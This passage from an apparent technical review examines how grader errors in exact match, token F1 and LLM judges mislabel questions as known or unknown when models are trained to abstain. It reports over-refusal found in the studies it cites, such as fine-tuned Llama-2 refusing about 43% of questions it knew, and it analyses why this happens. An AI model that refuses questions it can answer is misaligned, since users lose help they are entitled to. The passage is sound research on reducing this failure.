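Those percentages assume that the grader's errors are independent from one answer to the next, but a grader often repeats the same error. If "Leo Messi" is missing from the alias list, the grader rejects all ten answers from a model that always writes "Leo Messi" and none from a model that always writes "Lionel Messi".

Three patterns of error could each produce an average sensitivity of 94%, but they affect the labels very differently. The table shows the share of perfectly known questions that each rule would label known.

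| Where the false rejections fall | All ten correct | At least seven of ten | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of the answers to every question | 54% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 30% of the answers to one question in five | 81% | 93% | Almost 100% |
| Every answer to 6% of the questions | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Assuming independent errors makes the all-ten rule look much worse than it would be if errors clustered, and makes the other two rules look better. In the last row, every rule mislabels the same 6% of questions, and neither more samples nor a lower threshold would help. Two labeling runs would always agree on those questions, whereas in the first row, two runs under the all-ten rule would disagree about half the time.

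Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that false rejections cluster on particular questions. If lexical matching had an independent 10% chance of rejecting each correct answer, the all-ten rule could label at most 35% of TriviaQA questions known, even for a model that knew every answer. Cheng and colleagues labeled 45% of the test questions known for Llama-2-7b-chat. Either their grader rejected a smaller share of correct answers than the one in Wang and colleagues' data, or its mistakes fell mostly on particular questions. Both may be true, but a missing alias would produce clustering.

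False acceptances can also cluster. Suppose the question is "Which river flows through Frankfurt am Main?" and the reference answer is "Main". A model that repeats the question in its reply, as in "The river that flows through Frankfurt am Main is the Rhine", passes lexical matching every time, so the all-ten rule would label this question known.

If a 1% average false-acceptance rate came entirely from questions like this, the any-success rule would mislabel 1% of the unknown questions instead of 82%. Gekhman and colleagues' counts limit how common independent false acceptances could have been. They labeled 34% of the training questions unknown, which means exact match rejected all 170 answers to each. If the independent false-acceptance rate had been above about 0.6%, they would have labeled fewer than 34% unknown, even if the model had known nothing.

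The fine-tuned model's low accuracy on the unknown test questions is weaker evidence against missing aliases, because exact match graded those answers too. If the model always gave a correct answer in a form the dataset did not list, the question could have looked unknown both before and after fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions with more than one correct answer, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a single correct answer can have several names.

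Matching errors can cluster by subject, for example in questions about dates. A model that writes the month first would fail lexical matching on every question whose only reference answer puts the day first, and abstention training could teach it to decline all of those questions.

Clustering makes the errors easier to find. Ten answers to a question may contain only two or three distinct strings, so a reviewer can check all ten grades by reading each string once. Questions where the model repeats one rejected answer are the most useful to check first, since they include both correct answers missing from the alias list and mistakes the model makes consistently.

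*SAGE-QA* (2026) automates part of this work by having an LLM judge compare each answer that failed exact match with every reference and keep the highest score. Regrading only the rejected answers can recover correct paraphrases but does not fix false acceptances, so the method suits exact match better than lexical matching. Under the any-success rule, even a few mistakes by the judge could undo the benefit.

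### Long answers and length bias

An answer's length can also affect its grade. If a response of *n* words contains every word of an *r*-word reference once, its token F1 is 2*r* / (*n* + *r*). For a two-word reference, a correct response scores at least 0.5 only if it has six words or fewer. Exemplars that elicit short answers largely avoid this problem, and Gekhman and colleagues found that exact match and token F1 were strongly correlated in their data. The problem is more likely with chat models, which usually answer in sentences.

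Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, measured the effect by asking models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. They tested seven ways of grading answers on four datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA and SQuAD, which supplies a passage to read) with four models of about 7 billion parameters. Three of the methods count shared words, two compare numerical representations of the texts, and two use a language model as the judge. Four people also judged whether each of 450 answers from one of the models was equivalent to the reference.

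Token F1 with a cutoff of 0.3 agreed with the human graders at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.17 to 0.21. The F1 form of ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, had a kappa of 0 at a cutoff of 0.5, the level expected by chance. A possible explanation is that, by the length formula, nearly every full sentence fails at that cutoff, whether it is right or wrong.

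The recall form of ROUGE-L ignores the length of the response. With a cutoff of 1.0, it accepts any response that contains all the reference's words in order, even with other words in between, so it is close to lexical matching. Its kappa was 0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 between pairs of human graders. The LLM judges came close to the human level. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could get a high recall score by listing several wrong answers alongside the right one.

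Across their experiments, token F1 had a rank correlation of −0.6 with response length, while ROUGE-L recall and the prompted LLM judge had correlations of about 0. This matters when a developer uses the grades to choose a confidence signal for abstention. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Santilli and colleagues prove that grading errors unrelated to the uncertainty score pull the measured AUROC toward 0.5. Their result simplifies to

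measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*u* + *v* − 1),

where *u* is the share of accepted answers that are correct and *v* is the share of rejected answers that are wrong. With Gekhman and colleagues' figures, *u* is 1 and *v* is 0.9, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would measure 0.77. Every method shrinks by the same proportion, so the best one should still come out ahead given enough data.

The ranking of uncertainty methods can change if length affects both the grades and the uncertainty scores. One common score is based on the probability of the whole response, which falls with every extra word. A word-overlap grader also penalizes extra words, so the score and the grades agree partly because both depend on length. In Santilli and colleagues' experiments, counting the tokens in the response was competitive with real uncertainty methods under the word-overlap graders but ranked last under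 the LLM judges.

They also trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer was correct. The scores of a probe trained on ROUGE-L grades had a rank correlation of magnitude 0.7 with response length, while those of a probe trained on an LLM judge's grades had a correlation of about 0. The first probe had apparently learned much of its grader's length bias. A model trained to abstain using labels from a length-biased grader could likewise learn to decline questions that call for longer answers, even when it knows the answers.

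## Errors from language models used as judges

An LLM judge can recognize "Leo Messi" as Lionel Messi without an alias list, so it avoids many of the false rejections that matching rules cause. But its grades depend on what the judge model has learned and on how the developer words the grading prompt.

### What the judge reads

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, publish the full prompt for their judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompt contains the question, the expected answers from the dataset and the proposed answer. The judge must say whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one in the context of the question, replying only "yes" or "no". Six solved examples show it what to accept and reject.

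With this prompt, the judge can grade the Toledo question without knowing anything about Belize, because it only has to decide whether "Punta Gorda Town" and "Punta Gorda" mean the same thing. With broader prompts, the judge has to decide whether the response is correct, so it can rely more on its own knowledge. Some judges get no reference answer and have to rely on their own knowledge entirely.

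### Grading without a good reference

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reference answer matters. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to questions about mathematics, reasoning and finance. Three analysts graded each response, and the researchers dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the responses, and each verdict was the majority over five runs.

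The study measures agreement between judge and humans by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two graders who each accept 60% of answers would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.79.

The table shows the results for four of the judges, separated by whether the judge could answer the question itself.

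| Judge | No reference, judge could answer | No reference, judge could not | Human reference, judge could answer | Human reference, judge could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Without a reference answer, three of the four judges did much worse on questions they could not answer themselves, and Phi 4 did little better than chance. A judge is unlikely to reject a plausible mistake if it has learned the same mistake as the model it grades. Self-grading without references is therefore especially risky. A model that always wrongly answers Belmopan will probably also accept that answer, so the question will look known.

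Human-written references raised the judges' agreement with the analysts in every comparison. They mattered more than the strength of the judge, since Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

Wrong reference answers can make a judge less reliable. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references for 40 questions in MT-Bench, a popular test of chat models, and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3. When the researchers gave GPT-4o wrong references for questions it could answer correctly, it often followed them, and kappa fell to 0.21, from 0.46 with no reference.

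Judges can also make the opposite error and overrule a correct reference. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists "knowledge bias" among the systematic errors of judges. Direct measurements of overruling are scarce, but the table allows an indirect test. If judges often overruled references in favor of their own wrong answers, they should agree with humans less on questions they could not answer correctly. With human references, agreement dropped clearly only for Phi 4 and rose for GPT-4o and Yi. Frequent overruling therefore seems unlikely, although kappa values from different sets of questions are not strictly comparable.

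These kappas come from long worked solutions, which the analysts marked wrong if any part was wrong. Short factual answers are easier to grade, and Krumdick and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which some judges agreed very closely with people on TriviaQA and similar questions. Kappa doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes were false acceptances or false rejections, which a developer needs to know before choosing a labeling rule.

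### Wording, strictness and model family

Evidence is mixed on whether the wording of the judge's prompt affects its verdicts. Krumdick and colleagues rephrased their prompt and found no meaningful difference, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* lists prompt sensitivity among judges' systematic errors. Even if rewording has little effect on average, it could still change many verdicts on doubtful answers.

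Changing the judge model can matter more. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial work, GPT-5.2 was the stricter judge in 14 of the 18 comparisons where the judges differed significantly. The paper warns that absolute scores do not carry over from one judge to another. A developer who labels half the questions with one judge and half with another could therefore apply two different standards of knowing, even with the same threshold.

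A judge may also favor answers from its own model family. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) tested this with Qwen3.6-Plus, which was both the judge and one of the ten models evaluated. Two independent judges regraded all 16,800 answers, and the comparison showed no significant favoritism toward Qwen models. The estimated bias of Qwen3.6-Plus toward itself was positive when measured against one independent judge and negative when measured against the other. Krumdick and colleagues report that human references reduce such bias, which may help explain why it doesn't always appear.

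In labeling, every answer comes from the same model, so a judge that favored that model would push labels toward "known" across the whole dataset, and the bias would not be visible in the results. On a leaderboard, which compares models, favoritism can instead change their order.

### Hedges and refusals

A response such as "It may be Punta Gorda, but I'm not sure" names the right town without committing to it. A developer has to decide whether this counts as a correct answer or an abstention, and the judge has to apply that decision consistently.

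In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how well judges detect abstentions. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, and many of the questions have no definite answer. The researchers also count expressing uncertainty or pointing out a flaw in the question as abstention. To check the judges, they graded 300 question-response pairs by hand. The table shows the share of real abstentions each judge missed and the share of its flagged responses that were not abstentions.

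| Judge | Abstentions missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17% | 14% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 25% | 6% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 4% | 89% |

The judges missed between 17% and 25% of abstentions. The two larger models raised fewer false alarms than the smallest one but missed more abstentions. The judges therefore made different errors despite having similar accuracy, and a larger judge is not necessarily a safer choice.

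The judge's prompt also included a label indicating whether the question called for abstention, with a warning that the label could be wrong. No such label is available when sorting questions into known and unknown, so judges might do worse there. But refusals to short factual questions are usually blunter than the responses in this benchmark.

When a refusal goes undetected, the correctness judge treats it as an ordinary answer and will normally mark it wrong. This pushes the question's label toward "unknown" even though the model never attempted an answer. Searching for a fixed phrase does not reliably solve the problem. An and colleagues count any response containing "I don't know" as an abstention, which works for their trained model because it always abstains with that phrase. But an untrained model might write "I don't know the district well, but its capital is Punta Gorda," which the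 search would wrongly count as an abstention.

### When two judges agree

An and colleagues checked their judge by having a second one, Gemma2-9B-IT, grade the same answers and computing kappa between the two. The last column below shows the estimated rate of disagreement, assuming each judge accepted a share of answers equal to the accuracy they report for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

| Dataset | Kappa | Share of answers accepted | Implied disagreement |
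|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.956 | 66% | 2.0% |
| Natural Questions | 0.912 | 41% | 4.3% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 0.828 | 73% | 6.9% |
| SimpleQA | 0.932 | 7% | 0.9% |

The judges rarely disagreed on SimpleQA, but they also accepted few answers, so there is about one disputed answer for every eight accepted ones, compared with about one for every 33 on TriviaQA. A developer training on SimpleQA could therefore have much less confidence in the "known" labels than they would expect from the kappa of 0.932.

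When two judges give opposite verdicts on an answer, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates on SciQ must add up to at least 6.9%. Comparing verdicts doesn't give an upper limit, because it can't detect errors that both judges make. For example, two copies of one judge would have a kappa of 1 even if half their grades were wrong.

Two judges can make the same mistake when a question has several valid answers but only one reference. An and colleagues found such questions in SciQ when they read some of the disputed answers. Sometimes one judge accepts a valid alternative and the other rejects it. Both could just as easily reject it, and kappa would count that as agreement. Such shared errors have many chances to occur because both judges read the same references and instructions. Measuring them requires comparing the judges' grades with careful human grades.

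### Grader choice and uncertainty methods

Some recipes sort questions by an uncertainty score instead of by accuracy, and researchers choose a score by testing how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of grader can change which score performs best. The paper compares word-overlap measures with LLM judges on several question-answering datasets. The graders disagreed substantially about which answers were correct, so they ranked the uncertainty methods differently.

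The researchers then picked the most favorable grader for each method, as someone promoting that method might. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own text, ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases when they averaged several judges and in 44.4% with the most favorable grader. Even answer length rose from 31% to 56%, consistent with the length bias of word-overlap graders.

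To reduce judge error, one study calculated each method's AUROC separately under several combinations of judge model and prompt, then averaged the results. The standard deviation of the estimate was as much as 0.04 with one judge and fell by about half with four. Averaging four independent measurements would also halve it, so much of the variation between judges behaves like random noise. Averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share.

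A developer labeling questions needs a verdict on each answer, which several judges can provide by majority vote. If three judges each made independent errors on 5% of answers, the majority would be wrong on only 0.7%, but if all three erred on the same answers, it would still be wrong on 5%. Split votes can also identify answers for a person to read. Ielanskyi and colleagues similarly suggest using disagreement among judges to find and exclude problematic questions.

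### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backward from the share of answers it accepts to the share that are actually correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. It rearranges the formula for measured accuracy that applied to matching rules. Writing true accuracy for *p* and collecting the terms that contain it gives

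measured accuracy = true accuracy × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity).

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing gives the correction:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The formula requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, which means the judge must accept a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones.

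Lee and colleagues use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as an illustration. A developer might ask the model 10,000 questions, take one answer to each, and label a question known if this judge accepts the answer. If the judge accepts 6,000 answers, the corrected share is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so the model answered about 5,000 questions correctly.

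| | Labeled known | Labeled unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Answer wrong | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The correction fixes the total, but 2,000 labels are still wrong, and the formula can't identify them. It implies only that a question labeled known has a 75% chance of having been answered correctly, and a question labeled unknown has a 12.5% chance. The developer could match the corrected total by switching 1,000 randomly chosen questions from known to unknown, but about 750 of those labels were probably right, so the switch would add more errors than it removed.

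The correction also fails when applied to the tally for one question. If this judge rejected all ten answers, the corrected accuracy would be (0 − 0.3) / 0.6 = −0.5, which is impossible. This can happen because of sampling noise, and because the judge's rates of 0.9 and 0.7 are averages over many questions, while the judge may accept every correct answer to one question and none of the correct answers to another.

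When a rule labels a question using several answers, it can magnify or suppress errors in individual grades. The measured share of known questions depends on errors in the final labels, so the developer should have people regrade all the answers to a sample of questions, apply the same rule to the human grades, and calculate sensitivity and specificity from the resulting labels.

The number of human-graded answers also limits the precision of the corrected share. In the example, if the judge's error rates were estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers graded by humans, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.41 to 0.59, no matter how many answers the judge graded. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot with about ten answers of each kind to decide which kind to add more of to narrow the interval most.

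Their correction remains valid when the model gets more questions right in one dataset than in another, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change, because a judge could be very good at comparing dates and poor at comparing chemical names. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* therefore allows error rates to differ between groups of answers.

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's average score and adds the average difference between human and judge grades in a smaller sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* finds that it is often, though not always, more reliable for the same amount of human grading. This approach also corrects only the average, not individual labels.

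Both methods still require some human grading. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit will often not apply to a judge with a correct reference answer on short factual questions, because comparing two names is easier than recalling one.

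### Judges or string matching

An LLM judge with a good reference is usually better than exact match for labeling rules that require most or all answers to be correct, because it can accept paraphrases, reordered dates and full sentences that exact match would reject. Exact match is still safer when one correct answer is enough (the any-success rule), especially with many samples, because it accepts so few wrong answers.

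Matching is also cheaper than using a judge, which takes 800,000 calls to grade ten answers to each of 80,000 questions. Because a model often repeats itself, a developer can avoid most of those calls by grading each distinct answer to a question only once. This also prevents the judge from giving different grades to identical answers.

A judge's mistakes are harder to explain and repair than those of a matching rule, where a person can usually see what went wrong and add an alias. Changing the judge's prompt to fix one verdict may also change others, so the developer should keep the judge model, prompt and decoding settings fixed for the whole dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues found that greedy decoding was crucial to their abstention judge's performance, while adding examples to its prompt did not help.

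### What a human-checked sample should contain

The sample should come from the model and prompt that produced the labels, because error rates measured on another model's answers may not apply. It should include both accepted and rejected answers from every major subject and answer type. Hedges, refusals and answers more or less specific than the reference should be oversampled, since they are uncommon but hard to grade. Some questions should appear with all their sampled answers, so that the developer can measure errors in the questions' labels as well as in the grades of individual answers.

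If the sample overrepresents some kinds of answers, the developer must weight the results to match the full dataset. For example, a judge might accept 6,000 answers and reject 4,000. Reviewers check 100 from each group and find two wrong answers among the accepted and ten correct ones among the rejected. Counting the sample directly gives a sensitivity of 98/108, or 91%. Scaling each group to its full size gives 5,880 correct acceptances and 400 false rejections, for a sensitivity of 94%. Kirichenko and colleagues balanced their 300 pairs partly by the verdicts of a first-pass judge, so the share of abstentions that the judges miss might be different in an ordinary mix of responses.

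Reviewers should grade independently before they see the judge's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. In the AbstentionBench check, the annotators worked separately and then discussed every case on which they disagreed. A written policy on near misses, such as a county instead of a town, would settle many disagreements in advance.

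Human graders also disagree. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, all three analysts gave the same verdict only 54% of the time, although their material was much harder than trivia. Removing unclear cases makes a judge look better than it will on a full dataset, so the developer should report how many there were and either grade them under the policy or drop the same kind of question from training.

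Kirichenko and colleagues used half their sample to improve the judge and the other half to test it. This avoids scoring the judge on answers already used to tune its prompt. With 150 test pairs, an accuracy of 88% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The number of wrong answers used to test a judge should depend on the labeling rule. If a judge accepts none of 100 wrong answers, its false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If its errors are independent, a judge with a 3% rate would accept at least one of ten wrong answers 26% of the time. That is far too often for the any-success rule but harmless under a seven-of-ten rule. To rule out a false-acceptance rate above 0.1%, the judge would have to reject about 3,000 wrong answers without accepting any.

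## How the threshold and mislabeled questions affect abstention training

A model trained on a mislabeled question learns the wrong response to it. This can also affect other questions, because a model that learns to refuse one question becomes more likely to refuse others that it represents in a similar way.

### When similar questions get opposite targets

Suppose a training set contains 100 questions about the capitals of small districts, and the model's hidden states for them are so similar that it learns the same probability *r* of starting a refusal for all of them. The 60 questions labeled unknown have a refusal as their target, and the 40 labeled known have an answer. The loss from choosing between refusing and answering is −60 ln *r* − 40 ln(1 − *r*), which is lowest at *r* = 0.6. With greedy decoding, the model then refuses all 100 questions, including the 40 labeled known. If only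 30 of the targets were refusals, *r* would be 0.3, and the model would probably answer all 100, including the 30 labeled unknown.

Greedy decoding can produce a refusal even when refusals are a minority of the training targets, because a fixed refusal sentence always opens the same way, while the probability of answering is divided among the possible answers. Suppose the model refuses with probability *r*, equal to the share of refusals in the targets, and its most likely answer gets a share *q* of the remaining probability. Greedy decoding then refuses when *r* > (1 − *r*)*q*, or *r* > *q* / (1 + *q*). For *q* = 0.6, this happens when refusals exceed 37.5% of the targets. The effect is weaker if the answers are full sentences that share an opening.

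This simplified model also suggests that label errors matter most when they go mainly in one direction. Suppose 40 of the 100 questions are really unknown. If 10% of the known questions and 10% of the unknown ones are mislabeled, the number of refusal targets rises only to 42. But if a strict grader marks 20% of the known questions unknown and makes no opposite mistakes, the number rises to 52. The language model may then refuse the whole group, even though it knows most of the answers.

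Real models can partly tell such questions apart and can also memorize individual labels. *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (2019), which studies ordinary classifiers, notes that deep networks tolerate some label noise but can also fit random labels. A model that memorizes a wrong label may refuse that question without changing its behavior on others.

Zhu and colleagues measure how often similar questions have opposite labels with the "conflict rate for similar samples" (CRSS). For each unknown question *i*, they find the known question *j* whose hidden state *h*<sub>j</sub> has the highest cosine similarity to *h*<sub>i</sub>, and count a conflict if the similarity exceeds a cutoff τ<sub>sim</sub>:

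CRSS = (number of unknown questions with max<sub>j</sub> cos(*h*<sub>i</sub>, *h*<sub>j</sub>) > τ<sub>sim</sub>) / (number of unknown questions).

Conflict rates were substantial across models and datasets even at a cutoff of 0.97. But the rate counts a question with one known neighbor and fifty unknown ones the same as a question with an even mix, although the model would face much less contradiction in the first case. The rate also tends to rise as the training set includes more known questions, because each unknown question has more chances of closely matching one.

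An and colleagues found a similar overlap, which they attribute to label noise such as lucky guesses and correct answers in the wrong format. They argue that it can cause both over-refusal and continued hallucination. But overlap alone doesn't prove that any label is wrong, because a model may know only one of two similar facts.

### The threshold experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested how the threshold affects a trained model. They used 78,899 TriviaQA questions for training, 8,763 for validation and 11,313 for testing. Since they sampled ten answers per question, they could set the threshold anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. They built a dataset for each threshold and used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-2-7b-chat on its targets.

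Cheng and colleagues' main measure, the truthful rate, is the share of questions that a model either answers correctly, whatever their label, or refuses when they are labeled unknown. As the threshold rose, the models gave fewer correct answers and more correct refusals, and the truthful rate increased. They conclude that raising the threshold makes a model more truthful but less helpful.

They used a threshold of 1.0 to compare training methods. The first three columns of figures below are for TriviaQA.

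| Method | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Truthful rate | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% | 61.47% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% | 69.92% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% | 66.51% |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | 35.90% | 40.57% | 76.47% | 65.21% |
| Best of ten | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% | 67.95% |
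| Hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR) | 27.36% | 48.55% | 75.91% | 72.30% |

The main result, a truthful rate of 78.96%, comes from the best-of-ten method, which samples ten responses to each question and uses a second trained model to pick one. This takes much more computation than the other methods, which generate one response per question. For comparison, a model that refused every TriviaQA test question would have a truthful rate of 54.95%, the share of questions labeled unknown.

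Supervised fine-tuning caused heavy over-refusal. The original model had answered 45.05% of the test questions correctly ten times out of ten, and these were labeled "known". The fine-tuned model refused about 43% of them, or 19.24% of all test questions. It also answered some questions labeled "unknown", and at least 31% of those answers were right.

DPO, which trains on pairs of responses, raised the share of correct answers from 28.57% to 39.30%. The pairs rank a correct answer above a refusal for known questions, and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. The model therefore learns explicitly that refusing a known question is a mistake, whereas supervised fine-tuning only shows it the right response. Correct refusals fell by 7.6 percentage points, and on Natural Questions, where three quarters of the labels were "unknown", that loss outweighed the gain in correct answers.

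Since both methods used the same labeling rule, mislabeled questions cannot be the only cause of over-refusal. The amount of training probably matters too. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, the version with the lowest validation loss wrongly refused many known questions, so they used the last version instead.

HIR combines the datasets for all ten thresholds and states a confidence level before each question, which avoids some contradictory targets. If the model answered a question correctly seven times in ten, the target is an answer under some confidence levels and a refusal under others. HIR had a higher truthful rate than supervised fine-tuning across the thresholds, perhaps partly because the stated level accounts for the difference between the targets.

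### A yardstick that moves with the threshold

Cheng and colleagues do not say whether they relabeled the test questions at each threshold. They probably did, because they describe each threshold as producing a different dataset, and each dataset includes test questions. If so, part of the rise in the truthful rate comes from relabeling the test questions.

Raising the threshold can change a test question's label from known to unknown but never the reverse. Every refusal that was correct at the lower threshold remains correct, and some that were wrong may become correct. The score for correct answers doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the labels. Raising the threshold can therefore increase a model's truthful rate, but not reduce it, when the model's responses stay the same.

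For example, a model might answer 50 of 100 test questions, 40 of them correctly, and refuse the rest. Suppose the original model had answered 25 of the refused questions correctly less than half the time, 15 between 50% and 90% of the time, and 10 every time. With a threshold of 0.5, 25 refusals count as correct and the truthful rate is 65%. With a threshold of 1.0, 40 count as correct and the rate is 80%.

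Using the threshold-1.0 test labels throughout would make the scores comparable but would still favor refusal. On a question the original model answered correctly nine times out of ten, refusing would always earn credit, while answering would earn it only when the answer was right.

Cheng and colleagues trained models with DPO at thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0, with several weights on an extra supervised fine-tuning term in the loss. With the term, models trained at 1.0 scored 3 to 6 percentage points higher, a gap that a change in the test labels could easily produce. Without it, the model trained at 0.5 scored higher, 74.28% to 66.14%, because the model trained at 1.0 sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal sentence that the grader checked for.

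The shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals do not depend on the test labels, so they allow a fairer comparison. In the threshold experiment, they show most clearly that models trained at higher thresholds refuse more often and answer fewer questions correctly.

### Wrong labels or more refusals

Raising the threshold moves the intended boundary between known and unknown questions and changes which ones are likely to be mislabeled. At a threshold of 0.5, these are questions the model gets right about half the time, while at 1.0 they are questions it almost always gets right, which pass or fail by chance. Raising the threshold also increases the share of training targets that are refusals, which could make the model more reluctant to answer even if every label were correct.

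To isolate the effect of the share of refusals in the training data, a developer could start with questions whose labels are nearly certain, such as those the model answers correctly at least 95% or at most 5% of the time over many samples and prompts. They could then train models on equally large sets containing 20%, 50% and 80% refusals. The threshold and label quality would stay fixed, so any difference in how often the models refused would come from the share of refusals.

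To isolate the effect of wrong labels, a developer has to keep the ratio of known to unknown labels fixed. In a set of 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown questions, swapping the labels of 500 questions from each group would make 10% of the labels wrong and leave the refusal share at 50%. Marking 1,000 known questions as unknown would also make 10% wrong, but would raise the refusal share to 60%. To judge whether a trained model is less able to tell known from unknown questions or just more reluctant to answer, the developer could also rank its answers by confidence. Zhang and colleagues do this with average precision, which is higher when correct answers rank above wrong ones and does not depend on how often the model refuses.

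In the closest published experiment, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for two other models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat, and tested it against the labels made for Llama-2-7b-chat itself. Using other models' labels changed both the wrong labels and the share of refusals.

| Source of training labels | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All refusals | Known questions refused |
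|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 28.57% | 6.00% | 65.43% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.35% | 3.31% | 78.33% | 61% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 8.85% | 1.71% | 89.44% | 81% |

Many of the borrowed labels must have been wrong for Llama, since the models can answer different questions. Over-refusal rose sharply, but Cheng and colleagues point out that the borrowed datasets also contained many more refusals. The experiment shows that badly matched labels can do a lot of harm, but it doesn't separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of the extra refusals.

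### Selecting questions by certainty

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce over-refusal. As motivation, they report that training on correctness-only labels cut accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. Those figures come from Cheng and colleagues' experiment, where 45.05% and 24.65% are the shares of questions labeled known under the all-ten rule. They are not the original model's accuracy, because the model can also correctly answer questions that fail the rule. In Zhu and colleagues' own tests, which used a different prompt, the same model's accuracy was 54.0% on TriviaQA and 29.3% on Natural Questions.

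CRaFT selects training questions by certainty as well as correctness. For open-ended questions, certainty is the average similarity between the model's ten answers, calculated from numerical representations of their meaning. CRaFT keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest.

Zhu and colleagues argue that certainty changes more smoothly than correctness as the hidden state changes. In their proof, the probability of the correct token can jump suddenly, but that probability is a smooth function of the hidden state, like entropy. A better reason to expect certainty to separate the groups is that two questions with identical hidden states have the same probabilities and therefore the same certainty, while the most likely answer may be right for one question and wrong for the other.

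CRaFT's selection may also give the model little training in refusing questions on which it is confidently wrong. If a model gives the wrong answer "Belmopan" ten times out of ten, its accuracy is zero but its certainty is high, so CRaFT will tend to leave the question out of the unknown set.

The results below compare CRaFT with training on correctness-only labels. Each pair gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers, and the remaining responses are refusals.

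| Model and test | Original model | Correctness-only labels | CRaFT | Truthful helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 | 19.7 → 23.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 | 4.7 → 6.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 18.8 → 21.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 | −0.1 → 0.4 |
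| Llama-3-8B, MMLU (multiple choice) | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 20.4 → 34.0 |

The last column is Zhu and colleagues' own score. They define it geometrically, but it simplifies to

score = correct − wrong × (original correct / original wrong).

The original model scores 0, as would a version of it that refused questions at random. On Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B scored −0.1 after correctness-only training, so its refusals were no better targeted than random ones.

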